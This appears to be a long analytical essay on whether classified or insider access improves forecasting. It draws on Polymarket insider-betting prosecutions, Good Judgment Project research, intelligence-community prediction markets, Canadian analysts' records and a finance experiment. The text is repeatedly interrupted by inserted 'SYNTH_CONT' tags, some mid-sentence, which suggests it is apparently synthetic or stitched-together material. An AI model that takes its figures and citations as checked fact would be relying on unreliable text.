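Unlike the statistics, criminal cases can provide evidence of what a particular bettor knew. In April 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army soldier who had helped plan the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke opened a Polymarket account in late December, staked about $33,000 on roughly 13 bets, and made about $410,000. He pleaded not guilty, as ABC News reported in *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). Cohen (2026) reported in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* that his trial was due to begin on 7 December.

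If the allegations are true, Van Dyke had the kind of secret that Nye described. Yet he allegedly bet on four outcomes: that US forces would be in Venezuela by the end of January, that Maduro would be out, that the United States would invade, and that President Trump would invoke war powers. The Justice Department names only the first two as having paid out. Van Dyke could have known about a raid without knowing whether Polymarket would count it as an invasion, or what legal steps the president would take.

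Israel has had several similar cases. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* describes the arrest of two suspects in February 2026, charges against an air force officer in May, and the arrest of an air force major in August. The officer charged in May claimed that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling". If he was even partly right, many people with access to secrets were betting, and only a few of them have been taken to court.

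### Company leaders and AI progress

Leaders of AI companies also have secrets, such as the test results of models they have not released. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored AI forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

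Inside knowledge could explain this ranking, but other explanations fit equally well. The leaders already believed in rapid progress and had commercial reasons to say so. People who always predict rapid progress will look good whenever it happens, whether or not they have inside knowledge. One fast trend also decided many of the forecasts over the 18 months together, much as a single air strike decided many bets. Company leaders also partly control what they are forecasting, since they choose how much to spend on a model and when to release it.

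Todd's own record suggests that much of good forecasting can come from belief rather than secret information. Writing from outside the companies in March 2025, Todd argued that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. The accompanying forecasts were better than most, though they still underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives another reason to doubt that secrets were essential. The median respondent to a survey expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 40% in 2025, and it reached 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on two of the software and computer-use tests, but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

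The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The superforecasters' larger errors in Todd's comparison may therefore come from their starting assumptions about AI. Different prior beliefs probably explain most of the gap between superforecasters and company leaders on the general speed of progress, while access to secret information should help more with narrow questions about the next model. A fairer test of access would compare the leaders with outsiders who were equally optimistic to begin with.

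### Insiders choose their questions

An officer who knows nothing about a coming strike has no reason to bet on one. Win rates on Polymarket therefore cover only the occasions when somebody thought they knew the answer, and leave out the questions that their access to secrets didn't help them answer. Losing bets also attract less attention. If an officer bets on an operation that the government then cancels, journalists and prosecutors have no suspicious profit to find.

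Governments' successes are selected in a similar way. People who defend secret intelligence cite Ukraine in 2022 more often than Iraq in 2002, when American agencies wrongly concluded from secret sources that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A fair estimate of the value of secrets would count every forecast, including the dull ones, as some forecasting tournaments have tried to do.

Decisive secrets could be common enough to make a few people rich and still have little effect on such an average. Suppose public forecasters average a Brier score of 0.15 over 100 questions. An insider has the decisive fact on five of them and scores 0.01 on those, but only matches the public's average on the other 95. The insider's average over all 100 is 0.143. So small a difference might not be detectable in a tournament, even if one of the five questions was whether a war was about to begin.

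## The case that handling matters more than access

The insider in that calculation judged the other 95 questions exactly as well as the public did. Suppose instead that reading the files made the insider slightly worse on those questions, scoring 0.16 rather than 0.15. The insider's average over all 100 questions would then be 0.153, and the public would have the better score despite the insider's five decisive facts.

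On the third view, losses like this are common, because information helps only those who can weigh it. Results then depend mostly on the judge's skill, whether the judge learns how earlier judgments turned out, and how the judge's forecasts are combined with other people's. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers came to this view through the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in the tournament that produced the superforecasters. The statistician Ville Satopää worked with them to measure what the best forecasters did differently. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion about when to trust experts' intuition. None of them was writing mainly about secrecy, so applying their findings to secret files requires a further inference.

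### A noisy judge with better information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its model with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads.

| Forecaster | What the forecaster sees | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, uninformed | Nothing | 25% | 0.188 |
| Steady, informed | The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
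| Biased, informed | The first toss, but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.130 |
| Noisy, informed | The first toss, but takes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.250 |

The noisy forecaster has seen everything that the steady, informed one has, yet scores worse than someone who saw nothing. The unrelated toss makes the predictions worse, much as an irrelevant report might if an analyst mistook it for evidence. Over many games the noisy forecaster's predictions still average 25%, the true rate, so anyone checking only for bias would find nothing wrong.

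Both informed, unbiased forecasters change their predictions from game to game. For the steady one, all of that variation follows the outcome. The variance of the steady forecaster's predictions is 0.0625, and their covariance with the outcome, which measures how much the two move together, is the same. The noisy forecaster's predictions have the same covariance but three times the variance, 0.1875, and the extra 0.125 is noise.

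### How the model separates the three

Researchers can't see which signals a real forecaster has noticed, so the model infers them from many forecasts. It treats all the evidence bearing on an event, including evidence that has yet to appear, as adding up to a single number $Z^*$, and the event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. Each forecaster has a reading of the evidence, $Z$, based on some relevant signals and some irrelevant ones. Both numbers follow a normal distribution, and $Z^*$ has a variance of 1. The three components are then

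$$\text{bias}=E[Z]-E[Z^*],\qquad \text{information}=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*),\qquad \text{noise}=\mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*)$$

Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing about the event, to 1, for someone who knows everything. If $\gamma$ is a forecaster's information and $\Phi$ is the function that converts a normal score into a probability, the forecast is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

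This formula assumes forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Otherwise the method would fail, because forecasters who knew how noisy they were would make their forecasts less extreme and become indistinguishable from steady forecasters with less information.

A single forecast cannot show whether bias, noise or a lack of information caused an error. Across a hundred questions, however, bias appears as a gap between the average forecast and how often the events happen. Information appears as forecasts that rise and fall with the outcomes, and the remaining variation is noise. In this model, noise includes overconfidence as well as random scatter, because both spread forecasts too far from the base rate.

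### What set superforecasters apart

The researchers applied the model to yes-or-no questions from the tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They coded "yes" as a change from the status quo. The project had assigned volunteers at random to training and to teams, but chose superforecasters, the top 2% each year, by their past scores. The last three columns below give each component's contribution as a percentage of the first group's expected Brier score.

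| Comparison | Actual Brier score | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained, then trained | 0.21, 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained people: alone, then in teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Untrained individuals, then superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Lower noise accounts for half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third, and better information for about a sixth. By the model's estimate, about 20% of these questions ended in change, so someone who answered 20% every time would have scored 0.16. The untrained volunteers did worse, scoring 0.19, even though they had all the world's news available.

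Superforecasters did have much more information than untrained individuals (0.60 compared with 0.32 on the model's scale). Putting the published estimates back into the model shows that untrained people would improve by about 0.016 if they had the superforecasters' information but kept their own bias and noise. They would improve by about 0.060 if they had only the superforecasters' low noise. The same extra information would help someone already as steady and unbiased as a superforecaster more than it would help an untrained person, improving their forecasts by about 0.025.

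These figures are less certain than their decimal places make them look. The model gets the gap between the two groups about right but overstates both scores, giving roughly 0.25 and 0.13 when the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term may include patterns the model fails to describe. Erratic forecasters also seldom finish in the top 2%, so the project partly selected for low noise when it chose superforecasters.

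Noise is not always the main thing to fix. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same model to language models trained to forecast under different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score gained more from information than any other version did, but little from lower noise.

### Did superforecasters just read more?

One objection is that skilled forecasters do better simply because they work harder at collecting public information, and some evidence supports this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events, found that political knowledge and working in teams that shared information both predicted accuracy.

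The best reply comes from the training experiment. Volunteers who took a short course in probability had the same estimated information as those who did not, 0.34 in both groups, but their noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70 and their scores improved slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. Because the project assigned the course at random, earlier differences in diligence can't explain the result. Later differences may explain some of it, though. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the course took about an hour and that people who took it went on to make more predictions per question.

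The objection is partly right about superforecasters, who did use more information than ordinary trained teams. The gap was small 60 days before a question closed and grew as the date approached, presumably because more news was appearing for attentive people to find. But all the information they used was public, so if diligence explains their success, that is a reason to read more widely and doesn't show that they needed a clearance. The tournament also can't show what superforecasters would have done with good secret information, because nobody gave them any.

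### When combining forecasts helps

Random errors tend to cancel when people's forecasts are averaged, but errors they share do not. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that the average of twelve independent judgments has only 29% as much random error as one judgment. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of twelve still has 74% as much error as one judgment. Overlapping racing statistics added little for the same reason. If all twelve judges have read the same forged report, averaging will reduce the error from their different interpretations of it but not the error from the forgery they all relied on.

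Averaging can also waste good information. Suppose two analysts in the coup example have each read a report and raised their forecast from 20% to 43%. If they read the same report, 43% is the right combined forecast. If their reports came from independent sources, the right forecast is 69%. The average is 43% either way, so anyone combining the forecasts has to know what each one was based on.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) works out how far to move the average in such cases. The more the forecasters' information overlaps, the less the average should move. Forecasters usually "extremize" by pushing the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. For the two analysts this would be a mistake, because it would lower their 43% average when their separate reports both raised the probability. The average should instead move further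 from the 20% where they started. For this reason, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) recommends that forecasters settle on a base rate first and then adjust it for what they know about the case.

Averaging a group's forecasts can dilute what one well-informed member knows. In *Warning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, Satopää imagines one person who always knows how a coin has landed and another who has no idea. The first puts the chance of heads at 0% or 100% and the second puts it at 50%, so their average is 25% or 75%, which is much less accurate than the first person's forecast alone.

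The 2022 study tested several ways of combining the tournament forecasts. Averaging untrained people's probabilities improved their expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and discarding information. Prediction markets reduced both noise and bias and extracted the most information. For superforecasters, plain averaging did as well as the more elaborate methods, except shortly before the event. Satopää and his coauthors infer that superforecasters disagreed mostly because of noise and held back few private facts. This is consistent with their having shared news in teams, but it does not show how much news they had gathered.

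In 2014 Satopää argued that differences in information often matter more than noise. In the 2021 tests, however, allowing for noise or bias made the model fit the tournament data better, while allowing people in the same group to have different information made little difference. But the volunteers all had access to the same public news, whereas intelligence agencies often restrict each secret to a few people with an approved need for it, so their analysts may differ more in what they know. If so, averaging their forecasts would waste more information, and a market or a frank discussion could help more.

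*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes a prediction market that US intelligence ran on the government's classified network. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, trading for points instead of money. The market's forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. People with clearances produced both, so differences in access probably don't explain the gap, although the market may have attracted better forecasters. Few analysts used the results, and one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market. Its funding ran out in 2020.

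### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistakes in judgment, while Klein had studied people who judged well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must offer cues reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

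Nursing in neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not say how. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

Experts can't tell which situation they are in from how sure they feel. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality, so weak evidence that repeats itself makes people overconfident. Experts are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A statistical model of each clinician's judgments almost always did better on new cases than the clinician did. The model had no extra information, but it applied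 the clinician's method the same way every time.

Some secret work meets the two conditions. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise, alongside chess masters and test pilots. Interpreters see similar objects repeatedly, the picture doesn't change while they study it, and later pictures can show whether they were right. Shanteau put intelligence analysts among the poor performers, with stockbrokers and court judges. This is a crude judgment of a whole occupation, and researchers have since measured analysts' calibration directly.

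The same analyst may predict where a convoy will be tomorrow and whether a government will survive the decade. The analyst soon finds out whether the first prediction was right, but may have changed jobs before the answer to the second is known. Kahneman thought that analysts' good feedback on short-term questions could make them overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is slow, sparse and ambiguous.

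Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Conversely, a correct warning of attack can be recorded as a false alarm if the government strengthens its defences in response and the enemy calls off the attack. Judging whether an informant is lying is harder still, because a good liar learns which cues the other side trusts.

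Access can sometimes supply the reliable cue that a task lacks. Kahneman and Klein doubt that public information can predict how a stock will do, because the price would already reflect it. But an executive who has seen next week's results has a useful cue, and will soon learn how the market reacts.

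## Do people with classified access forecast better?

The best-known evidence is a claim that amateurs using public news beat US intelligence analysts with access to secret files by about 30%. The claim is based on a real comparison, but the two groups differed in many ways besides access. Researchers working with the US and Canadian governments have come closer to an answer by scoring analysts' forecasts and by checking whether analysts improve after reading a classified report. No published study appears to have randomly assigned access to classified information.

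### The 30% claim

David Ignatius reported in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013 that the best forecasters in the superforecasters' tournament had beaten the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets by about 30%. His source was an unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project. The column, *More Chatter Than Needed*, followed Edward Snowden's leak of documents showing how much of the world's communications the National Security Agency was collecting, and Ignatius doubted that so much data led to better judgment. Tetlock added that too much information can sometimes overwhelm analysts and make their forecasts less accurate.

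The figure has appeared in several versions. Tetlock, in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, put it at "25 or 30 percent" and said the comparison was with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. In 2017 Mellers and colleagues wrote that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%, citing a paper by Seth Goldstein and three coauthors. In a 2026 copy of its track-record page, Good Judgment still called itself "over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts". The last two versions replace the market with the analysts themselves, and accounts of the result often credit superforecasters alone.

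Ignatius can't have been reporting Goldstein's final results, because the questions in that study ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, note that fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest he may have seen figures from the previous year, but they don't know.

### What Goldstein compared

Goldstein managed the tournament at IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. He and his colleagues compared forecasts on 139 questions that appeared both in the public tournament and on the analysts' classified prediction market. Good Judgment's best method had an average squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the market. Its error was 34.7% smaller, which doesn't mean that the volunteers were right 34.7% more often.

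Oliver checked which forecasts went into the winning method and found that they came from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm that the pool was mixed, and acknowledge that imprecise wording on their company's website added to the confusion about who the volunteers were. As an indirect comparison, they note that in the following year a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the method that had beaten the analysts' market. But that comparison used different questions and included no cleared analysts.

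The fullest review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), points out that the result depended heavily on how Good Judgment combined its volunteers' forecasts.

| How Good Judgment combined the forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Weighted poll, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
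| Plain average | Notably worse |

The weighted poll gave more influence to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile. Goldstein and colleagues chose it after the results were known, because it was the most accurate of Good Judgment's methods on these questions. Choosing a method this way usually exaggerates its advantage, though they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

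The row comparing two markets is the most useful for judging the effect of access. Volunteers with only public information did about as well as analysts who could also use secrets. This fits Tetlock's remark that superforecasters beat Good Judgment's own public market by about the same margin as the project beat the classified one. If secrets gave the analysts an advantage on these questions, something else offset that advantage.

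Several things could explain why the analysts forecast less accurately than Good Judgment's volunteers. A classified market can admit only people with clearances, so it has fewer traders to correct a bad price. Of the thousands who registered for this one, only several hundred traded regularly. The analysts could also bet on questions outside their field. One reader, replying to technicalities and colleagues, suggested that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Good Judgment's volunteers received $150 gift cards for a year's forecasting, which may have kept them trying. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that pay and the method of combining forecasts might explain the difference, or that analysts might have trusted secret information too much because it was secret.

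The thin market is probably only part of the explanation. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared a prediction market with polls of teams in a large forecasting competition and found no statistically significant difference between them. Small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger groups of weaker ones. The study also found that markets run by an automated dealer were more accurate than those where traders deal with each other, especially on questions that attracted little trading. The analysts' market already used an automated dealer. Giving more weight to proven forecasters may therefore have mattered more than using a poll instead of a market.

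The scoring may also have favoured Good Judgment's poll. Goldstein and colleagues averaged the daily Brier scores for each question, then averaged across questions. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the chance of any event that would close a question early. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, can only happen on day 10, and the question stays open for 100 days if it doesn't. The first day's forecast makes up a tenth of the question's score if the event happens, but only a hundredth if it doesn't. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is then 71%. Good Judgment rewarded its poll forecasters on this measure, while people trading in either market had no reason to try to score well on it.

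Finally, the sponsors had to publish every question, so they could hardly ask about a covert operation or a weapons programme known only to intelligence agencies. The questions on which secrets would have helped most were therefore probably missing.

### Classified reports against a classified market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compares the analysts' prediction market with the agencies' own written reports. Because people with clearances produced both, the comparison mainly shows how much accuracy can vary among people who all have access.

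Stastny and Lehner studied 41 reports from 2012 to 2014, covering more than 30 regions. Each gave the consensus of leading specialists from several agencies. The reports rarely gave numbers, so the researchers turned their vague statements into questions whose answers could be checked. In their invented example, a report expresses "moderate confidence" that a country faces a greater risk of widespread violence, and the matching question is whether fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 people in a single week before a certain date. They wrote 99 usable questions and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then read them and estimated the probability that each report implied for the matching questions.

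The market's probabilities missed the outcome (1 or 0) by 0.302 on average, and the reports' by 0.416. Newer information seems to explain little of the market's advantage, even though the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. The advantage was largest, at 0.170, when the delay was 35 days or less, and almost disappeared when it was more than 50 days. When the readers updated the reports' forecasts to allow for recent events, the reports' average miss fell only to 0.394.

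Some of the error attributed to the reports may have come from readers misinterpreting them. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. Policymakers would presumably have had the same trouble.

Neither the market nor the reports did well by an absolute standard. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Events happened 27% of the time when the market gave them a 60% to 80% chance, and 9% of the time when readers thought a report implied a 40% to 60% chance. For comparison, the table includes a hypothetical forecaster who gives every event an 18% chance. The table's Brier scores come from a later reanalysis by David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency. He averaged over 258 individual readings instead of 99 questions, so small differences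 between rows mean little.

| Source of the forecast | Average miss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Reports, as readers interpreted them | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Reports, updated for recent events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Always 18% | 0.298 | 0.149 |

Nobody could have known that the base rate would be exactly 18%, but someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.163, and even someone who always said 0% would have scored 0.182, slightly better than the market. The specialists had written about these events because they seemed possible and important, and both they and the traders gave that too much weight. A warning can easily make an event seem more likely, even when most events that people warn about don't happen.

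Mandel sets out his objections in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019). The five readers, forecasting alone, were about as accurate as the whole market, so the result gives little support to the wisdom of crowds. He also doubted that the readers, who had just written down their own opinions, could set them aside when interpreting a report. Their own forecasts correlated with their interpretations at 0.52. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts almost perfectly predicted the accuracy of their interpretations.

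In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) argued that two sets of forecasts about the same events will be correlated even if neither influenced the other. If someone guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies the figures from a weather website, the two lists will agree closely because both are higher in summer. A better test is to compare one reader's interpretations with another reader's opinions, which can't have influenced them. The correlation averaged 0.26 when the interpretations and opinions came from different readers, and 0.43 when they came from the same reader. Lehner and Stastny concluded that readers' own opinions explained only about 12% of the variation in their interpretations.

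The reply is convincing on this narrow point, though five readers are too few for either side to be very sure. Mandel's other objection is harder to answer. Market traders choose their questions, decide when to forecast and learn how they did, and those who join may enjoy forecasting and be good at it. Report writers usually have to answer questions others give them. Any of these differences could explain why the market was more accurate.

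### Did reading the reports help?

Another part of the same study comes closer to testing the effect of access. The readers gave their own forecast for each question before and after reading the classified report, so the same person answered the same question with and without that document.

After reading the reports, the readers were more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91. If reading made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so Stastny and Lehner see no clear improvement. When readers changed their minds, they moved towards the report's forecast about 80% of the time, but 72 of these moves made the forecast better and 81 made it worse.

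In 37 cases, readers moved away from the forecast they thought the report implied. One reader began at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. Surprisingly, 32 of these 37 moves were improvements. Stastny and Lehner infer that readers learned from the reports' analysis of what was driving events, and sometimes used it to reject the reports' own forecasts. If so, the reports contained useful information that their authors had weighed badly, as people who think handling information matters more than having access to it would expect.

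The low base rate offers another explanation. Because 82% of the events never happened, lowering a forecast usually improved it, whatever the reason. If all 37 moves had been downward, like the one in the example, about 30 would have been improvements on average even if the readers had learned nothing. The actual figure, 32, is only slightly higher. The split between moves towards and away from the reports is real, but it may show only that the reports' probabilities were too high and that readers who resisted them did better.

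Mandel's reanalysis seems to show a much larger benefit. The readers' average Brier score was 0.194 before reading and 0.150 afterwards. If taken at face value, this is the best direct evidence that access to a classified report improves forecasts. The readers would also be slightly more accurate than the market, though that difference was not statistically significant.

But there is something odd about the 0.150. Scores that lie between 0 and 1 and have an average of $m$ cannot have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, greater than

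$$\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.150 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.357, and Mandel reports 0.355. Scores can be that spread out only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, which would mean that readers were almost always nearly certain, and completely wrong about 15% of the time. That would be a drastic change from before they read the reports, when their scores had a standard deviation of 0.238. The figures for the precisely worded questions alone have the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.364 and a limit of 0.365. A single misprint is therefore unlikely, and there may be an error in the data or the calculation.

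Lehner and Stastny do not discuss the 0.150 figure in their reply. Unless someone rechecks it against the original data, the count of 113 improvements to 91 is safer evidence, and it is consistent with a small benefit or none.

Even if the 0.150 were correct, it would not show how much the reports had helped. Between their first and last forecasts, readers also interpreted the report and considered what had happened since its publication, so they might have improved just by rethinking the question and remembering the news. No comparison group did this without a report. The readers were also experienced analysts with clearances, who may already have known many of the secrets the reports relied on.

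Accuracy varied more from reader to reader than it did with reading the reports. Mandel found that the most accurate of the five readers averaged 0.145 and the least accurate 0.362. Their sets of questions only partly overlapped, so luck and question difficulty explain some of the gap. Still, all five had clearances, and a government would probably have gained more by asking the most accurate reader than by giving a less accurate one another report.

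### The Canadian record

Analysts with secret information can forecast well and without overconfidence. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011 while covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Unlike most analysts elsewhere, they gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts of their reports, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Two experts from outside the unit decided whether the events had happened, and agreed on 90% of a sample they both judged.

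The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074, while someone who gave the base rate every time would have scored 0.240. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and they seldom hedged with probabilities near 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme after the fact, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to certainty, reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were more cautious on harder questions, although people in laboratory studies are usually more overconfident on those. They were also more cautious when a forecast mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that this was because analysts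 had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, which the handicappers at the racetrack did not have to do.

A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts. The researchers could score 2,013 of them, translating words such as "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were also well calibrated and somewhat underconfident.

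Accuracy in the 2014 study remained good when Mandel and Barnes included the forecasts they had first left out as hard to score. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and about 16% of all the relevant forecasts had no number because the wording was too vague. Mandel and Barnes added each group back in turn, giving partial scores to ambiguous outcomes and treating vague words as 50%. The average score, where lower is better, rose to 0.090 in one case and 0.097 in the other.

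It is harder to know how much of the accuracy came from secret information, since nobody without access answered the same questions. The analysts largely chose what to forecast, and some of their predictions would not have required classified information. For example, a well-read journalist might also have predicted that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. The superforecasters' average of 0.08 in the tournament is almost identical to the analysts' score, but the two groups answered different questions, so the scores don't show whether either group forecast better.

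For the same reason, the contrast between the Canadian and American results is weak evidence about the quality of either country's analysts. In Stastny and Lehner's study, the typical calibration gap was about 31 points for the reports and 22 for the market. An earlier study by Lehner and colleagues had readers put numbers on unclassified reports and found a gap of about 13 points. The Canadian analysts had access to secrets and their gap was also about 13 points, so the difference between the two Lehner studies is weak evidence that secrets damage calibration. Stastny and Lehner thought their questions were unusually hard.

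The Canadian analysts had a great deal of information and were not confident enough. This counts against a strong version of the sceptical view, which holds that people with more information than they can use will inevitably become overconfident.

### A trial that would settle it

Mandel argued in his commentary that the agencies should run better-controlled tests, giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who use ordinary methods, and changing one feature at a time. Those tests would show which method works best. Testing whether secret information helps would require changing only the forecasters' access to it.

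A trial could give cleared analysts questions in their own field and ask them to forecast each one using public sources. A computer would then decide at random, separately for each analyst and question, whether the analyst receives the classified file or spends the same time on further public reading. The analyst would then make a final forecast. Each analyst would have the file for some questions but not others, and each question would go to people with and without it. Differences in talent, training and motivation would therefore balance out on average, which they did not in Goldstein's comparison. Without the extra public reading, any improvement might come from spending more time on the question.

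The analysts would need to state numerical probabilities so that researchers could measure accuracy and overconfidence separately. It would also help if the researchers recorded beforehand which questions depend on a decision that somebody has already made, because a single average could hide a large benefit from classified access on those questions.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose the file improves the average Brier score by 0.02, and that the difference between a forecast with the file and a similar one without it has a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly what Mandel's figures imply for the gap between readers and the market. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, is about

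$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times 0.3}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 1{,}800$$

Stastny and Lehner had 258 readings, enough to detect an improvement of about 0.05 if the readings were independent. But forecasts on the same question share an outcome and tend to be right or wrong together, so a study would need somewhat more readings, and adding questions would help more than adding analysts. An intelligence agency could easily collect enough, since the American market collected many times more forecasts.

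A trial could randomly withhold files without endangering anyone if its forecasts never reached policymakers and other analysts kept working on the same subjects with full access. But someone who has read secret reports on a country for a decade will still use that knowledge when a file is withheld. Unless the trial also includes analysts who are new to the subject, it will measure the value of one more file and may underestimate the value of years of access.

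The larger obstacle is institutional. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence agencies do not systematically score their own forecasts, though they argue that doing so would be practical. When Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to make new forecasting projects last, 60% raised bureaucratic politics and 56% raised a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Many analysts reportedly worry that managers would hold such numbers against them. A trial of access would also put budgets at risk, since it might show that some expensive secrets make little difference to forecasts.

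## Is the information weak, or badly used? Evidence from finance

Privileged information can fail to help because it reveals little about the question, or because people use it badly. Researchers who study classified forecasts can seldom tell which, since they can't freely give the same secret file to other people for comparison. Finance allows better tests because profits and losses show how well traders did, and researchers sometimes know exactly what the traders had read. If other people do much better with the same information, it was useful and the first group used it badly. If nobody does well with it, the information is probably weak.

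### Tomorrow's newspaper

The writer Nassim Taleb conjectured that an investor who received each day's news 24 hours early would go bust within a year. The investment firm Elm Wealth tested a version of this idea in November 2023 and described the experiment in *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024). It gave $50 each to 118 young adults, nearly all of them graduate students in finance or business at selective American universities. It then showed them Wall Street Journal front pages from 15 days, one for each year from 2008 to 2022, with market prices blacked out.

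A player who saw Wednesday's paper, which reported Tuesday's events, could bet at Monday's closing prices on whether US shares and long-term US government bonds would rise or fall on Tuesday. Players could borrow to bet up to 50 times their money on each market. They kept whatever they had at the end, up to $100.

The players made 2,067 trades and got the direction right in 51.5% of them, which is hard to distinguish from tossing a coin. The average player gained 3.2%, but 45% of players lost money and 16% went bust.

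The front pages did contain useful information. Elm Wealth also invited five successful veteran traders, including the founder of a large hedge fund, to play. They were right about 63% of the time, and all of them made money. However, each skipped about a third of the opportunities, so together they made only about 100 trades, all on the same 30 price movements. One or two lucky days could explain much of their lead over the students.

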